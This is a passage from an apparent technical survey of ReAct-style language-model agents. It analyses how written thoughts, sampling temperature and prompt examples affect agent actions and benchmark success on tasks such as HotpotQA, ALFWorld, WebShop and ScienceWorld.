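- **Self-consistency first:** if the most common answer gets fewer than n/2 of the n votes, use ReAct instead. With 21 chains, this means 10 votes or fewer.

Both combinations scored higher than either method alone on both benchmarks, but neither rule detects a confident mistake. The first rule applies only when an agent gives no answer, so it would not have caught the faulty reasoning about San Marco. The second uses disagreement among chains as a sign that the model doesn't know the answer, so it misses errors when the model recalls the same wrong fact in most chains.

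The second rule also depends on temperature. At temperature 0 all the chains would in principle be identical, so the most common answer would get every vote and the program would never switch to ReAct. A higher temperature usually spreads the votes more widely and triggers the switch more often, even though the model's knowledge is unchanged. The n/2 threshold therefore suits a particular temperature and would need rechecking at another.

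### Zero-shot ReAct and structured tool calls

The original ReAct prompts are few-shot, but agent software often uses a zero-shot version, which contains no solved examples. In the notes to *ReAct Prompting*, Yao recommends one from LangChain, a library for building agents, for applying ReAct to other tasks. A zero-shot ReAct prompt typically lists the available tools and briefly describes each one and the input it needs. It then sets out the format: a thought, the name of a tool, the input for it, and an observation, repeated until the model is ready to give a final answer.

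Yao's HotpotQA prompt opens with an instruction to alternate thoughts, actions and observations, describes the three Wikipedia actions, and then gives six examples. Deleting the examples would leave a short zero-shot ReAct prompt.

The zero-shot version is easier to reuse, because a developer can add a tool by describing it, without writing new trajectories. But example trajectories show the model how long a thought should be, when to write one and what to do after a failed search. Without them, the model has to work these out from the instructions and its training. A result for one version may therefore not hold for the other, even though both are called ReAct.

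Many current agents use structured tool calls, also known as function calls, instead of commands written in ordinary text. The developer gives the model a formal description of each tool, including the name and type of every input. To use a tool, the model produces structured data, such as the name of the search tool with "High Plains" as the entity. The software runs the tool and returns the result in a separate message.

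This removes much of the parser's work. The call is separate from the surrounding text, so the software won't run a command that the model only mentions. The model's turn also normally ends after the call, which replaces the stop at "Observation". A call in the correct format can still be a bad choice, such as a search for the wrong San Marco.

An agent can make structured tool calls without following the ReAct pattern. *Language Agents* (2026), a set of lecture slides from Princeton NLP, presents the ReAct loop as a thought after each observation, followed by an action such as a tool call. However, the format of a structured call does not require a thought. A model may write reasoning before the call, reason in a separate field that the user cannot see, or make the call immediately. Some systems also let the model make several calls at once, in which case it cannot write a thought about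 the first result before choosing the second call.

### Editing a thought during a run

Because thoughts are ordinary text in the context, a person can correct an agent by pausing it, editing a thought and letting it continue. Yao and colleagues demonstrated this on an ALFWorld task about finding a keychain. The agent originally failed after writing a false statement in a thought. When a person instead deleted the false sentence from the thought on turn 17 and added hints to another on turn 23, the agent completed the task.

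The person had to edit only two thoughts, whereas steering the agent by hand could have taken dozens of typed commands. A thought can state a plan or belief that many later commands depend on, so editing one may change them all. Editing an action-only agent's record is less promising, since changing a few past commands may not change what it does later.

The demonstration covers only one task, and Yao and colleagues left a systematic study for later. The hints also gave the agent extra help, so its success does not show that removing the false sentence alone would have been enough. The person had to notice the mistake too, which is easier in a short household task than in a run with hundreds of steps.

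## How a written thought changes the probabilities of the next action

A thought changes an agent's next action by changing the text from which the model predicts that action. Without a thought, the agent draws its action a from p(a | c), where c is the context. With one, it first draws a thought z from p(z | c) and then an action from p(a | c, z). Adding up over every thought the model might write gives the overall probability of the action:

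P(a | c) = Σ_z p(z | c) · p(a | c, z).

Self-consistency uses the same sum, but for answers instead of actions. An agent usually writes just one thought before it acts, so a single run can go wrong even when most of the possible thoughts lead to a good action.

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the sum, written with a capital P, is not the same quantity as p(a | c), the probability the same model gives when it responds without thinking. The two would be equal if all the model's predictions were consistent with each other. In practice they can differ, partly because a direct response leaves the model no room to work through the problem.

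### What a thought can add

A thought would not help an agent that already acts optimally. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) proves this for settings where thoughts earn no reward, leave the environment unchanged and delay rewards, which count for less the later they come. An optimal agent could always skip the thought and immediately take the action it would have led to. Thinking helps only if the agent acts better after the thought than it would have before. *Quiet-STaR* (2024), which trains models to write thoughts between the tokens of a text, similarly says that a model that already predicted text optimally would gain nothing from such thoughts.

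So the benefit depends on what the model can't do directly, and intermediate computation is the clearest case. Hanna and Corrado had 11 open models add five four-digit numbers. When the models answered directly, none got more than 7.2% right. With the partial sums in the prompt, accuracy ranged from 28.5% to 96.1%. But Hanna and Corrado had written those sums themselves, leaving the models only one addition to do. The experiment therefore shows how much a correct thought can help, but it didn't test how often a model would write one.

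Writing down a recalled fact can help a model connect things it learned separately. *Why think step by step?* (2023) trained models on data in which only small groups of related variables appeared together. These models estimated probabilities much more accurately when they generated intermediate variables first. The advantage disappeared when the training data showed all the variables together. An agent looking for a knife might similarly benefit from writing that knives are often in drawers before it chooses where to go.

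A stated subgoal can select a skill the model already has. In another experiment, Hanna and Corrado trained a small network to walk to one corner of a grid after signal A and to the opposite corner after signal B. They then set a new task, which was to visit both corners in order. An agent that could output the signals itself learned this much faster than one that couldn't, even though the signals had no effect on the grid. The faster agent wrote A, walked to the first corner, wrote B, and walked to the second.

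Plans may matter more than calculations. *Thought Anchors* (2025) measured how much the outcome changed when a model resampled its reasoning from a given sentence onwards. Sentences that set out a plan or dealt with uncertainty had more influence than those that calculated something or recalled a fact. This may be partly because a model that loses a calculation can often redo it and get the same number, so the measure can give a necessary step a low score.

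### How a wrong thought commits the agent

The probability p(a | c, z) is conditioned on the thought z whether or not z is true. An agent that has written that the knife is in drawer 2 will probably open drawer 2, even if the knife is elsewhere.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) show how suddenly such a commitment can happen in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They took responses from GPT-3.5 and, at each token, sampled many alternative continuations to estimate how likely each final answer was. For one HotpotQA question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until the 34th token. There, greedy decoding chose a token that almost always led to the wrong answer, Mia Sara. Sampling would probably have done better than greedy decoding on this question, but one example chosen to illustrate the effect doesn't show how common it is.

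A thought can also follow a choice that the context has largely settled. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether two reasoning models would call a tool. A simple classifier could predict the decision well from a model's internal state before the model had written any reasoning. This early prediction matched the one it made at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. This is compatible with the sum over thoughts, because if the context makes nearly all likely thoughts lead to the same action, the action is predictable before the model writes any of them. Sometimes one word in the context can determine the decision. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) found that replacing a verb such as "write" with one such as "discuss" reliably flipped it.

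Esakkiraja and colleagues also altered the models' internal state to push them towards or away from a tool call. At the strongest setting, this changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, and the models often justified the new choice in their reasoning. When a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool was a volume control, one model reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. The experiment doesn't show that the state before the first token determined the decision, because the researchers kept altering it while the models were reasoning.

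### Three thoughts and two actions

Suppose an agent might write any of three thoughts, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first always leads to action A, and the other two always lead to action B. At a temperature of 1, the agent chooses B 60% of the time. If each thought counts as a single option, greedy decoding always picks the first thought and therefore chooses A.

At T = 0.5, the squares of the three probabilities are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.09, so A's share is 0.16/0.34, or about 47%. Below a temperature of about 0.42, A becomes the more likely action. Because B's probability is split between two thoughts, temperature can change which action is more likely, even though it never changes the ranking of the thoughts.

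An agent that chooses directly between action A, with probability 0.4, and action B, with probability 0.6, always picks B under greedy decoding. Writing a thought first can change the greedy action even if the overall probabilities of A and B at T = 1 stay the same.

The example treats each thought as one draw, but temperature acts on every token, so the wording of the thoughts alone can reverse the greedy choice. If both thoughts that lead to B begin with the same token, that token has probability 0.6, and the first token of the thought that leads to A has probability 0.4. Greedy decoding then chooses B, and at T = 0.5 the chance of A is 0.16/0.52, or about 31% instead of 47%.

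*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves that sampling each token at a low temperature differs from sampling a whole thought at that temperature. Token-by-token sampling adds up the probabilities of all the continuations of a token, then raises the total to a power. Whole-thought sampling raises the probability of each complete thought to that power before adding. In a two-token example from *Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026), token-by-token sampling puts 0.308 of the probability on answers that begin with a certain token, while whole-thought sampling puts 0.213 on them. Token-by-token sampling favours beginnings that many continuations share, even if each continuation is unlikely.

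### Many forks in one thought

A long thought has many points where two runs can diverge, but they are unevenly spread. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that models are nearly certain of most tokens in a chain of thought and uncertain about a small minority, which it calls forking tokens. Temperature mainly affects which tokens the model picks at these uncertain points.

An uncertain token is a fork only if the choice affects the model's reasoning. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) points out that a model may give "company" and "company's" similar probabilities even though the choice makes no difference to its reasoning. The paper tests for this by substituting one token for the other, letting the model continue, and checking whether the result changes.

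Longer thoughts don't necessarily make actions less consistent either. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) found that the number of plausible next tokens tends to shrink as a model writes. On science questions, accuracy also varied less for models that reasoned at length than for chat models of the same size. At 70 billion parameters, the standard deviations were 14.3 and 16.4 points, respectively. The two kinds of model were trained differently, so the length of the reasoning may not be the cause.

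They also found that the range of plausible next tokens widened again after a message from the environment upset the model's plan. Runs of the same task may therefore be especially likely to diverge just after a surprising observation.

### Small differences over many steps

If an agent has a 0.95 chance of repeating its usual action at each step, it will do so for 20 steps in a row in only about 36% of runs (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Over 50 steps, the share falls to about 8%.

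In real runs, an agent that departs from the usual path receives a different observation, so its next choice comes from a different context. It may also rejoin the usual path. For example, an agent that checks cabinet 3 before cabinet 2 has usually learned the same things once it has checked both. The 36% figure is the share of runs with identical actions, and many of the other runs may succeed too.

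### Why greedy decoding can loop

An agent that keeps repeating a failed command will continue to do so under greedy decoding as long as that command remains the most probable one. If sampling instead gives it a 10% chance of choosing a different action each time, it has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of doing so within ten tries, though the different action may be no better.

The chance of escaping may also shrink as the loop goes on. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that the longer a repetition had lasted, the more confident models became of continuing it. If the 10% chance halved with every repetition, the agent would have about a 19% chance of ever escaping. Randomness would then help mostly in the first few repetitions.

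Their measurements concern loops in written reasoning, not in actions. At temperature 0, a model with 1.5 billion parameters got stuck repeating itself in 30% of its responses to competition mathematics problems, while the much larger model that generated its training data did so in 4%. Every model looped less often as the temperature rose.

To find out why, Pipis and colleagues trained small models to walk through a graph in which one of five routes led to the goal. In one version, the training walks took the correct route 70% of the time and returned to the start 30% of the time. A model that cannot distinguish the routes splits the 70% evenly, giving each route 14%. Returning to the start is then the most probable move, so under greedy decoding the model keeps going back. A higher temperature breaks the loop but doesn't make the correct route more probable than the other four. When the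 training walks also included some wrong routes, the trained model's walks at a temperature of 1 averaged 67 tokens, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

In another version, the training walks followed randomly chosen routes and started again after a wrong one. The model learned this almost perfectly, but with slight preferences that persisted from one attempt to the next. With greedy decoding, it kept returning to the same one or two routes and reached the goal only 44% of the time, compared with about 99% with sampling. Sampling worked so well because the model gave the routes nearly equal probabilities and could try another after a failure.

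### What temperature should do to paths and success

The table shows the results of applying the temperature formula to the three calculations. These results assume that each thought or action is one draw and that only two actions are possible at each step.

| | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses A in the three-thought example | 100% | 47% | 40% | 37% |
| Follows the usual path for 20 steps | 100% | 95% | 36% | 2% |
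| Escapes a loop within ten repetitions | 0% | 12% | 65% | 94% |

None of these rows gives the chance of success. For that, suppose the agent begins with a plan z, which succeeds with probability s(z). Its overall success rate is

S = Σ_z p(z | c) · s(z).

Temperature changes the weights p(z | c). If every likely plan succeeds 80% of the time, S stays at 80% whatever the weights. The first prediction is therefore that temperature should change the path much more than the success rate when many paths work. This should hold only at moderate temperatures, since very improbable tokens can spoil any plan. In tests by Yang, Li and Holtzman, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and removing the limit on improbable tokens lowered accuracy from 78.5% to 75.9% for a 70-billion-parameter chat model and from 63.0% to 50.5% for an 8-billion-parameter one.

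Temperature should matter most where one early choice decides the outcome. Lowering it makes the model more likely to choose the plan it already favors, which helps if that plan works and hurts otherwise. If only one of two plans works and the model gives it a probability of 0.6, the agent succeeds every time under greedy decoding, 69% of the time at T = 0.5 and 60% at T = 1. If the model gives the working plan a probability of 0.4 instead, the agent succeeds 0%, 31% and 40% of the time.

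On a benchmark with one task of each kind, average success would be exactly 50% at every temperature, even though the success rate on each task changed a lot. Something similar could explain why Wu and colleagues found that average accuracy barely changed with temperature, although the best temperature differed from question to question. Repeated runs of a task should also agree more at low temperatures, even if that means they all fail. Testing this requires many runs of each task. *Thought Branches* (2025) makes a similar case for resampling, because a single chain of thought is only one of many the model could have written.

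The two predictions can apply to different parts of the same task. In WebShop, several searches may lead to a suitable product, so a different search term may not change the outcome. Buying ends the run, so if the agent settles on the wrong product in a thought just before buying, it cannot recover.

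## Benchmark comparisons of agents with and without thoughts

Researchers measure what thoughts contribute by running an agent on the same tasks with and without them and comparing the success rates. Yao and colleagues did this on four benchmarks in 2022, and ReAct scored higher than action-only prompting on all four. Results on newer models have been more mixed.

### The original results on PaLM-540B

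For each benchmark, Yao and colleagues used the same example tasks in every prompt, so no method could gain from having easier or more relevant ones. They made the action-only prompts by deleting the thoughts from the handwritten trajectories. The chain-of-thought prompts kept the reasoning but left out the actions and observations, and the standard prompts kept only the questions and answers. The table gives the percentage of tasks that PaLM-540B got right.

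| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER | ALFWorld, best prompt | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | 28.7 | 57.1 | – | – |
| Chain-of-thought | 29.4 | 56.3 | – | – |
| Self-consistency, 21 chains | 33.4 | 60.4 | – | – |
| Action-only | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |
| ReAct first, then self-consistency | 35.1 | 62.0 | – | – |
| Self-consistency first, then ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 | – | – |

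Thoughts added only about 2 points on the two benchmarks that use Wikipedia. On HotpotQA, ReAct scored below standard prompting, in which the model answered from memory without reasoning. ReAct scored 27.4% there, but 29.4% in a separate test on 500 randomly chosen HotpotQA questions. Using different questions changed the score more than adding thoughts did, so the gain on HotpotQA is weak evidence that thoughts help.

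The two combined methods matched the score of a 21-chain vote while sampling only three to five chains.

The WebShop result is less likely to be due to chance, because with 500 shopping instructions a gain of 9.9 points is about three times the standard error. The average score, which gives credit for partly suitable products, rose by only 4.3 points, from 62.3 to 66.6. Thoughts may therefore have helped mostly by turning partly suitable choices into complete matches, as in the run where the agent picked the right pack of banana chips.

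### Six prompts on ALFWorld

The largest gain came on ALFWorld, and its size depends on the prompts compared. Yao and colleagues wrote three example trajectories for each type of household task and made six prompts from them, one for each ordered pair. They ran each version on the same 134 games with greedy decoding. ReAct's success rate was 71% with the best prompt, 48% with the worst and 57% on average.

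The 71% figure overstates the method's performance because the same games were used both to choose the prompt and to score it. Someone who wrote a single prompt should expect a score closer to 57%, the average of the six prompts. If all six had been equally good, the best would have scored about 5 points above the average by chance. It scored 14 points above, so the choice and order of two examples probably mattered a good deal.

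The paper gives only the best overall result for action-only prompting, 45%. But it reports that ReAct's relative gain over the matching action-only prompt ranged from 33% to 90% and averaged 62%, which implies that action-only prompting averaged around 35%.

The action-only scores for the six task types have an unweighted mean of 64%, far above the overall 45%, probably because the paper chose the best prompt separately for each type. When the per-type scores are averaged, the gap between agents with and without thoughts is less than half as large as in the overall scores.

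| Basis of comparison on ALFWorld | Action-only | ReAct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best overall result | 45% | 71% | 26 points |
| Average of six prompts | about 35% | 57% | about 22 points |
| Best prompt for each task type, simple mean | 64% | 75% | 11 points |

ReAct scores higher overall on every basis of comparison, but on tasks that involve two objects, the best prompts of both methods tied at 41%.

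Yao and colleagues also tested more limited thoughts, modelled on an earlier robotics method called Inner Monologue. The model could use these thoughts to break down the current goal and state the current subgoal, but not to note that a subgoal was complete, work out the next one, or recall where an object was likely to be. The average success rate was 48%, 9 points below ordinary ReAct, and the best was 53%. The limited thoughts were also more frequent, so the experiment changed both the frequency and the content of the thoughts.

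### What went wrong in the HotpotQA runs

Yao and colleagues labelled 200 HotpotQA runs by hand, taking 50 correct and 50 incorrect ones from each of ReAct and chain-of-thought.

| | ReAct | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| **Among incorrect runs** | | |
| Reasoning error, including repeated steps | 47% | 16% |
| Search found nothing useful | 23% | – |
| Invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
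| Right answer in a form that did not match the label | 29% | 28% |
| **Among correct runs** | | |
| Invented facts or reasoning | 6% | 14% |

Both methods failed on over 70% of the questions, so these shares of failures can be converted roughly into shares of the whole benchmark. Chain-of-thought failed on about 40% of all questions because it invented facts. ReAct avoided those failures but failed on about 34% of questions because of reasoning errors, compared with 11% for chain-of-thought, and on another 17% because of unhelpful searches. The two methods had similar scores but failed for different reasons. If only correct answers with sound reasoning count, ReAct scores about 25.8% and chain-of-thought 25.3%, so chain-of-thought no longer leads.

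ReAct's reasoning errors include the loops that Yao and colleagues suspected were caused by greedy decoding. They did not rerun the questions with sampling, so the table cannot show how many of these failures a higher temperature would have prevented. The table does show what changed when a model that already reasoned was given access to Wikipedia. However, it omits the action-only agent, so it cannot show the effect of adding thoughts to an agent that already searched.

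Smaller models had difficulty learning ReAct from a few examples. With PaLM at 8 and 62 billion parameters, ReAct was the worst of the four prompting methods on HotpotQA. After fine-tuning on 3,000 successful trajectories, ReAct was the best of the four, and the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model.

### The same comparison on later models

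Two groups have since run nearly the same experiment. *ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) compared ReAct with an agent without thoughts, using ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments. For *SGG-ReflAct*, Jung and Jung (2026) rebuilt the agents in a single codebase and reran them with one random seed. Each pair in the table gives the success rate without thoughts and then with them.

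| Model | ALFWorld, Kim and colleagues | ALFWorld, Jung and Jung | ScienceWorld, Kim and colleagues | ScienceWorld, Jung and Jung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 → 85.1 | 78.4 → 80.6 | 50.2 → 55.9 | 53.6 → 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3 → 53.0 | 44.0 → 45.5 | 21.8 → 37.0 | 20.9 → 40.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6 → 29.1 | 28.4 → 29.9 | 14.2 → 27.5 | 13.3 → 18.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.7 → 81.3 | – | 46.4 → 53.1 | – |

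On ALFWorld, thoughts raised GPT-4o's success rate by 9 points in the first study and by 2 in the second. The second gain is only two or three extra games out of 134, too few to count as evidence of a benefit. The two studies agree more closely on ScienceWorld. With thoughts, GPT-4o-mini gained 15 points in one study and 20 in the other, perhaps because many science tasks require steps in a strict order.

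Kim and colleagues also tested an agent that planned once, at the first step, and then only acted. On ALFWorld it did at least as well as ReAct with all four models. With GPT-4o, for example, it succeeded in 85.8% of games, compared with 85.1% for ReAct. Much of the benefit on ALFWorld may therefore come from the opening plan. On the science tasks, however, the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 14.7% after planning once and 27.5% when it wrote a thought at every step.

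Thoughts can raise an agent's average success rate while making it fail at some tasks. They helped both GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B win some ALFWorld games that the models otherwise lost, but also made them lose some that they otherwise won. In one of these games, the agent needed a bar of soap. After taking a soap bottle from cabinet 1 and putting it back, the agent wrote a thought that led it to cabinet 1 again, and it got stuck in a loop and failed. When Kim and colleagues replaced that thought with a sentence relating the agent's situation to its goal, the agent searched elsewhere and succeeded.

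They also measured how strongly thoughts narrow the choice of action, using entropy:

H = −Σₐ π(a | c) log π(a | c).

Entropy is zero when one action is certain and rises as the probabilities spread out. Llama-3.1-8B's average entropy over all the steps of 134 ALFWorld games was 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with them. If these values use the natural logarithm, 1.23 is equivalent to an even choice among three or four actions, and 0.30 is close to certainty about one action. Once a thought has narrowed the choice this far, temperature has less influence on the action, though it still affects which thought the model writes.

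### Ordinary and reasoning models on three benchmarks

Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, ran ReAct with and without thoughts on 55 tasks from each benchmark, using two ordinary models and two reasoning models. The table shows how many tasks the agent solved, first without thoughts and then with them.

| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | HotpotQA |
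|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 42 → 46 | 43 → 39 | 17 → 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46 → 52 | 48 → 39 | 18 → 17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44 → 46 | 39 → 43 | 22 → 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 52 → 49 | 49 → 42 | 24 → 17 |

Thoughts helped in five of the twelve comparisons and hurt in seven. On WebShop, where they had added 10 points for PaLM, they lowered the scores of three of the four models and raised only DeepSeek-R1's. Zhou and colleagues conclude that acting directly suits WebShop because its decisions are structured and need little deliberation.

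Each task is worth 1.8 points, so small differences mean little. If the runs are independent, only the nine-task drop for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on WebShop exceeds two standard errors, and one such result in twelve comparisons could easily occur by chance. The table is therefore better evidence against a large, general benefit than for any particular pattern of gains and losses.

For the reasoning models, the action-only condition probably removed only part of the reasoning. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these models did well on ALFWorld without prompted thoughts because they could use their built-in reasoning.

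That reasoning caused a different problem when the models had to call tools. On a test of supplying the right inputs to a tool, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking both scored 16%, while the three ordinary models scored 83% to 89%. The two reasoning models tended to make up the tool's result instead of waiting for it. ReAct's original code prevents this by stopping the model at the word "Observation".

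### Switching built-in reasoning on and off

Researchers can often switch a newer model's built-in reasoning on or off without changing the prompt. *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark for using tools under complex constraints, found that most models did better with reasoning on, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 did not. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6's first query failed with reasoning off, so it adjusted the query's parameters and found the information. With reasoning on, it changed several parameters in every attempt and never reached a correct combination. In another case, a model needed the location of a clash. Without reasoning, it tried the two places named in the question in turn and found the answer. With reasoning, it tried to infer other locations and failed.

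*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes similar failures in a model that coordinates several tools. In one case, the model decided that it could not reach an online document, so it never searched for it. In another, it did a calculation in its thoughts and got it wrong, while the version without thoughts ran code and got it right. A thought can thus lead an agent to skip the action that would have shown the thought was wrong.

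The effect of thinking also depends on the type of action. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 as controllers of agents in simulated physical environments. Thinking before each action improved their results on perception and planning but lowered their success at precise movements such as alignment and navigation. *ToolSearcher* (2026) tested three general-purpose models on choosing tools from a large collection and found no overall improvement from turning on reasoning.

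Reasoning can also help later steps if it stays in the context. In *Reason to Play* (2026), eight reasoning models learned unfamiliar games by playing them. They solved between 11% and 65% of levels when their earlier reasoning stayed in the conversation, and between 13% and 31% when only past observations and actions did. The stronger models did much worse without their earlier reasoning, but at least one model did slightly better, since the lowest score rose from 11% to 13%. The paper's description of the result as a uniform collapse is therefore inaccurate.

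*The MiniMax-M2 Series* also reports that MiniMax-M2 did consistently better on agent benchmarks when it kept the thoughts from earlier turns than when they were deleted before each new call. The gains were largest on long searches and software engineering. These two experiments test whether thoughts help as a kind of memory. Comparing agents with and without a thought before the next action does not isolate that effect.

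### How often an agent should plan

An agent need not choose between planning at every step and never planning. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, treat each new plan as something with a benefit and a cost. If c is the context, p_old the current plan and p_new a plan the agent might write instead, the benefit is

A_plan(c) = E[V(c, p_new) − V(c, p_old)],

where V is the reward the agent can expect from then on and E averages over the plans it might write. The cost is

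C_plan = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise.

The first two terms stand for the text the model has to write and the time this takes. The third is for instability, such as going back and forth between subgoals, and has the form

C_noise = k · f · (1 − Q),

where f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans from 0 to 1, and k is a constant. With plans of quality 0.8, planning at every step gives a noise cost of 0.2k, and planning at every fourth step gives 0.05k. An agent should write a new plan only when A_plan is greater than C_plan.

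The formula explains why an intermediate planning frequency might work best, but the agents do not calculate it. To test whether one does, Paglieri and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B play Crafter, a survival game modelled on Minecraft, without solved examples in its prompt. It played 100 games at each of several planning frequencies. Between plans, the agent kept the latest plan in its context while choosing actions.

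| Planning frequency | Crafter score | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning at every step used about 69 times as many tokens as never planning and scored barely higher. Planning every four steps scored better than both, but the advantage is modest. Out of Crafter's 22 achievements, the scores correspond to roughly 7.5 for never planning, 8.3 for planning every four steps and 7.7 for planning at every step. The best frequency was also chosen after the results were known, like the best of six prompts on ALFWorld, so its score is probably a little too favourable.

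In the second environment, the agent had to find its way through a network of points while seeing only the part near its position. Planning at an intermediate frequency again worked best. The researchers counted how often the agent returned to the point it had occupied two steps earlier. It did this most often when it planned at every step, which fits the idea that a constantly changing plan makes an agent waver. The agent that never planned also doubled back often.

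Other models did not follow this pattern as closely. Llama-3.1-8B did sharply worse on Crafter the more it planned. Gemini 2.5 Flash navigated the network best when it planned rarely or not at all, perhaps because the task was easy for it. It did much worse on Crafter when it planned at every step, partly because of formatting errors in which it confused the marker for a plan with the markers it had learned for built-in reasoning.

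Paglieri and colleagues equate ReAct with planning at every step. That fits the dense thoughts used for Wikipedia questions, but not the sparse thoughts in the original ALFWorld prompts. In their tests, models told to plan only when necessary tended to plan either always or never. The ALFWorld prompts instead used example trajectories to show when to write a thought.

Training worked better than instructions. The researchers had the 70-billion-parameter model play Crafter, then trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate the games. A copy trained on both actions and plans scored 0.343, compared with 0.286 for one trained on the same actions without the plans. After reinforcement learning, the copy that could plan scored 0.387 using only 1,714 tokens, beating the much larger untrained model at its best planning frequency. When reinforcement learning was used without the imitation stage, the agent that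 could plan scored lower than the one that could not (0.210 versus 0.274), so whether planning helps depends on whether the model has learned to plan well.

### Planning first in a hardware-design benchmark

*Benchmarking AI Agents for Hardware Design Automation via MCP Tool Calling* (Liparulo and Pierri, 2026) compares two agent designs on routine engineering jobs, such as creating a component, adding ports and connecting them. The first is called ReAct, but here that means a loop in which a single agent makes one tool call per turn and isn't required to write a thought. In the second, called Plan-and-Act, one model writes a plan, another model call checks it, and separate workers carry out the steps. The main measure is coverage, the share of the expected tool calls that the agent completed correctly.

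With Llama-3.1-8B as the worker, planning first raised average coverage from 0.554 to 0.718. The gain was largest on tasks that referred back to earlier ones, where coverage rose from 0.113 to 0.650. However, the planner was Gemma 4 26B, a stronger model, so Llama had a better model's help as well as a different procedure. The single agent had also run with the settings that worked best for it on average. With settings chosen for the tasks that referred back, it reached 0.538 on them without a planner, which accounts for most of the gain on those tasks.

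When Gemma 4 26B was itself the worker, an initial planning step lowered coverage on the main tasks but raised it from 0.858 to 0.950 on longer sessions that mixed in unrelated debugging and version-control jobs. The separate workers may have helped by starting with a short context instead of the whole session.

Liparulo and Pierri also tested how temperature affects the single agent on three of their harder task sets. They averaged coverage over 16 combinations of prompt, tool description and history length.

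| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.896 | 0.889 | 0.881 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.539 | 0.523 | 0.553 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.247 | 0.235 | 0.243 |

The default temperature is 1.0 for the Gemma models and 0.8 for Llama. Average coverage changed by at most 0.03, the models kept the same ranking, and a lower temperature did not reliably reduce the share of failed tool calls. This agrees with the prediction that temperature matters little for average success when a task can be solved in many ways, though opposite changes on individual tasks could cancel out in the averages. Coverage also varied between runs of the same configuration.

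### Which part of the prompt did the work

Deleting thoughts from a few-shot prompt changes more than whether the agent reasons before it acts. The examples also become shorter and no longer explain why one action follows another. The agent writes less text overall and loses a running summary of what it has done. A difference in success rates measures the combined effect of these changes.

The examples in a ReAct prompt can matter more than the thoughts. When Zhou and colleagues removed the examples, the number of ALFWorld games solved out of 55 fell from 49 to 3 for GPT-4o and from 46 to 6 for Llama-3.1-70B. DeepSeek-R1 solved 11 fewer games and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 10 fewer. Removing the thoughts had reduced any model's total by at most 6 games. On HotpotQA, where the actions are simpler, removing the examples changed the results by at most three questions out of 55.

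Including worked examples in the prompt can also hurt performance. In the hardware-design benchmark, it cut Gemma 4 31B's average coverage to 0.571, from 0.956 with the model's best other prompt. The model's share of failed calls also fell, which suggests that it stopped acting on many tasks rather than acting wrongly. A comparison of agents with and without thoughts that uses only one set of examples may therefore reflect how the model reacts to that set.

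The instruction about what to think also has a large effect. Kim and colleagues told the agent to relate its current state to the goal instead of reasoning about the next action. On ALFWorld, this raised GPT-4o from 85.1% to 93.3% and Llama-3.1-8B from 29.1% to 60.5%. The smaller model gained more from this change than from having ordinary thoughts instead of none. However, they also rewrote the example trajectory to match, so the instruction alone may not explain the gains. Jung and Jung found a much smaller gain for Llama-3.1-8B with the same method, from 29.9% to 35.8%.

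Jung and Jung measured the effects of two such changes separately in a later experiment on ScienceWorld. Llama-3.1-8B had a success rate of 25.6% with neither change. Adding a list of subgoals to its context raised this to 27.5%. Also telling it to relate each thought to the current subgoal raised it to 33.6%, so most of the gain came from that instruction.

*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) tested an agent that divides puzzles among specialised roles and checks its solutions by running code. Given two attempts per puzzle, it solved 57.5% of them. Without its tool for writing down thoughts, it solved 51.75% and cost 32% less. A single call with chain-of-thought solved 30%, so most of the agent's improvement over the single call came from the rest of the system. According to the paper, the thinking tool may have helped because the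 model wrote more tokens, because it had a private place to write them, or both.

To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to change the content of the thoughts without removing them, or change the examples around them while leaving that content alone. Bhambri and colleagues did this on ALFWorld and WebShop, and their results conflict with the original account of why ReAct works.

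## Experiments that change the thoughts or the examples

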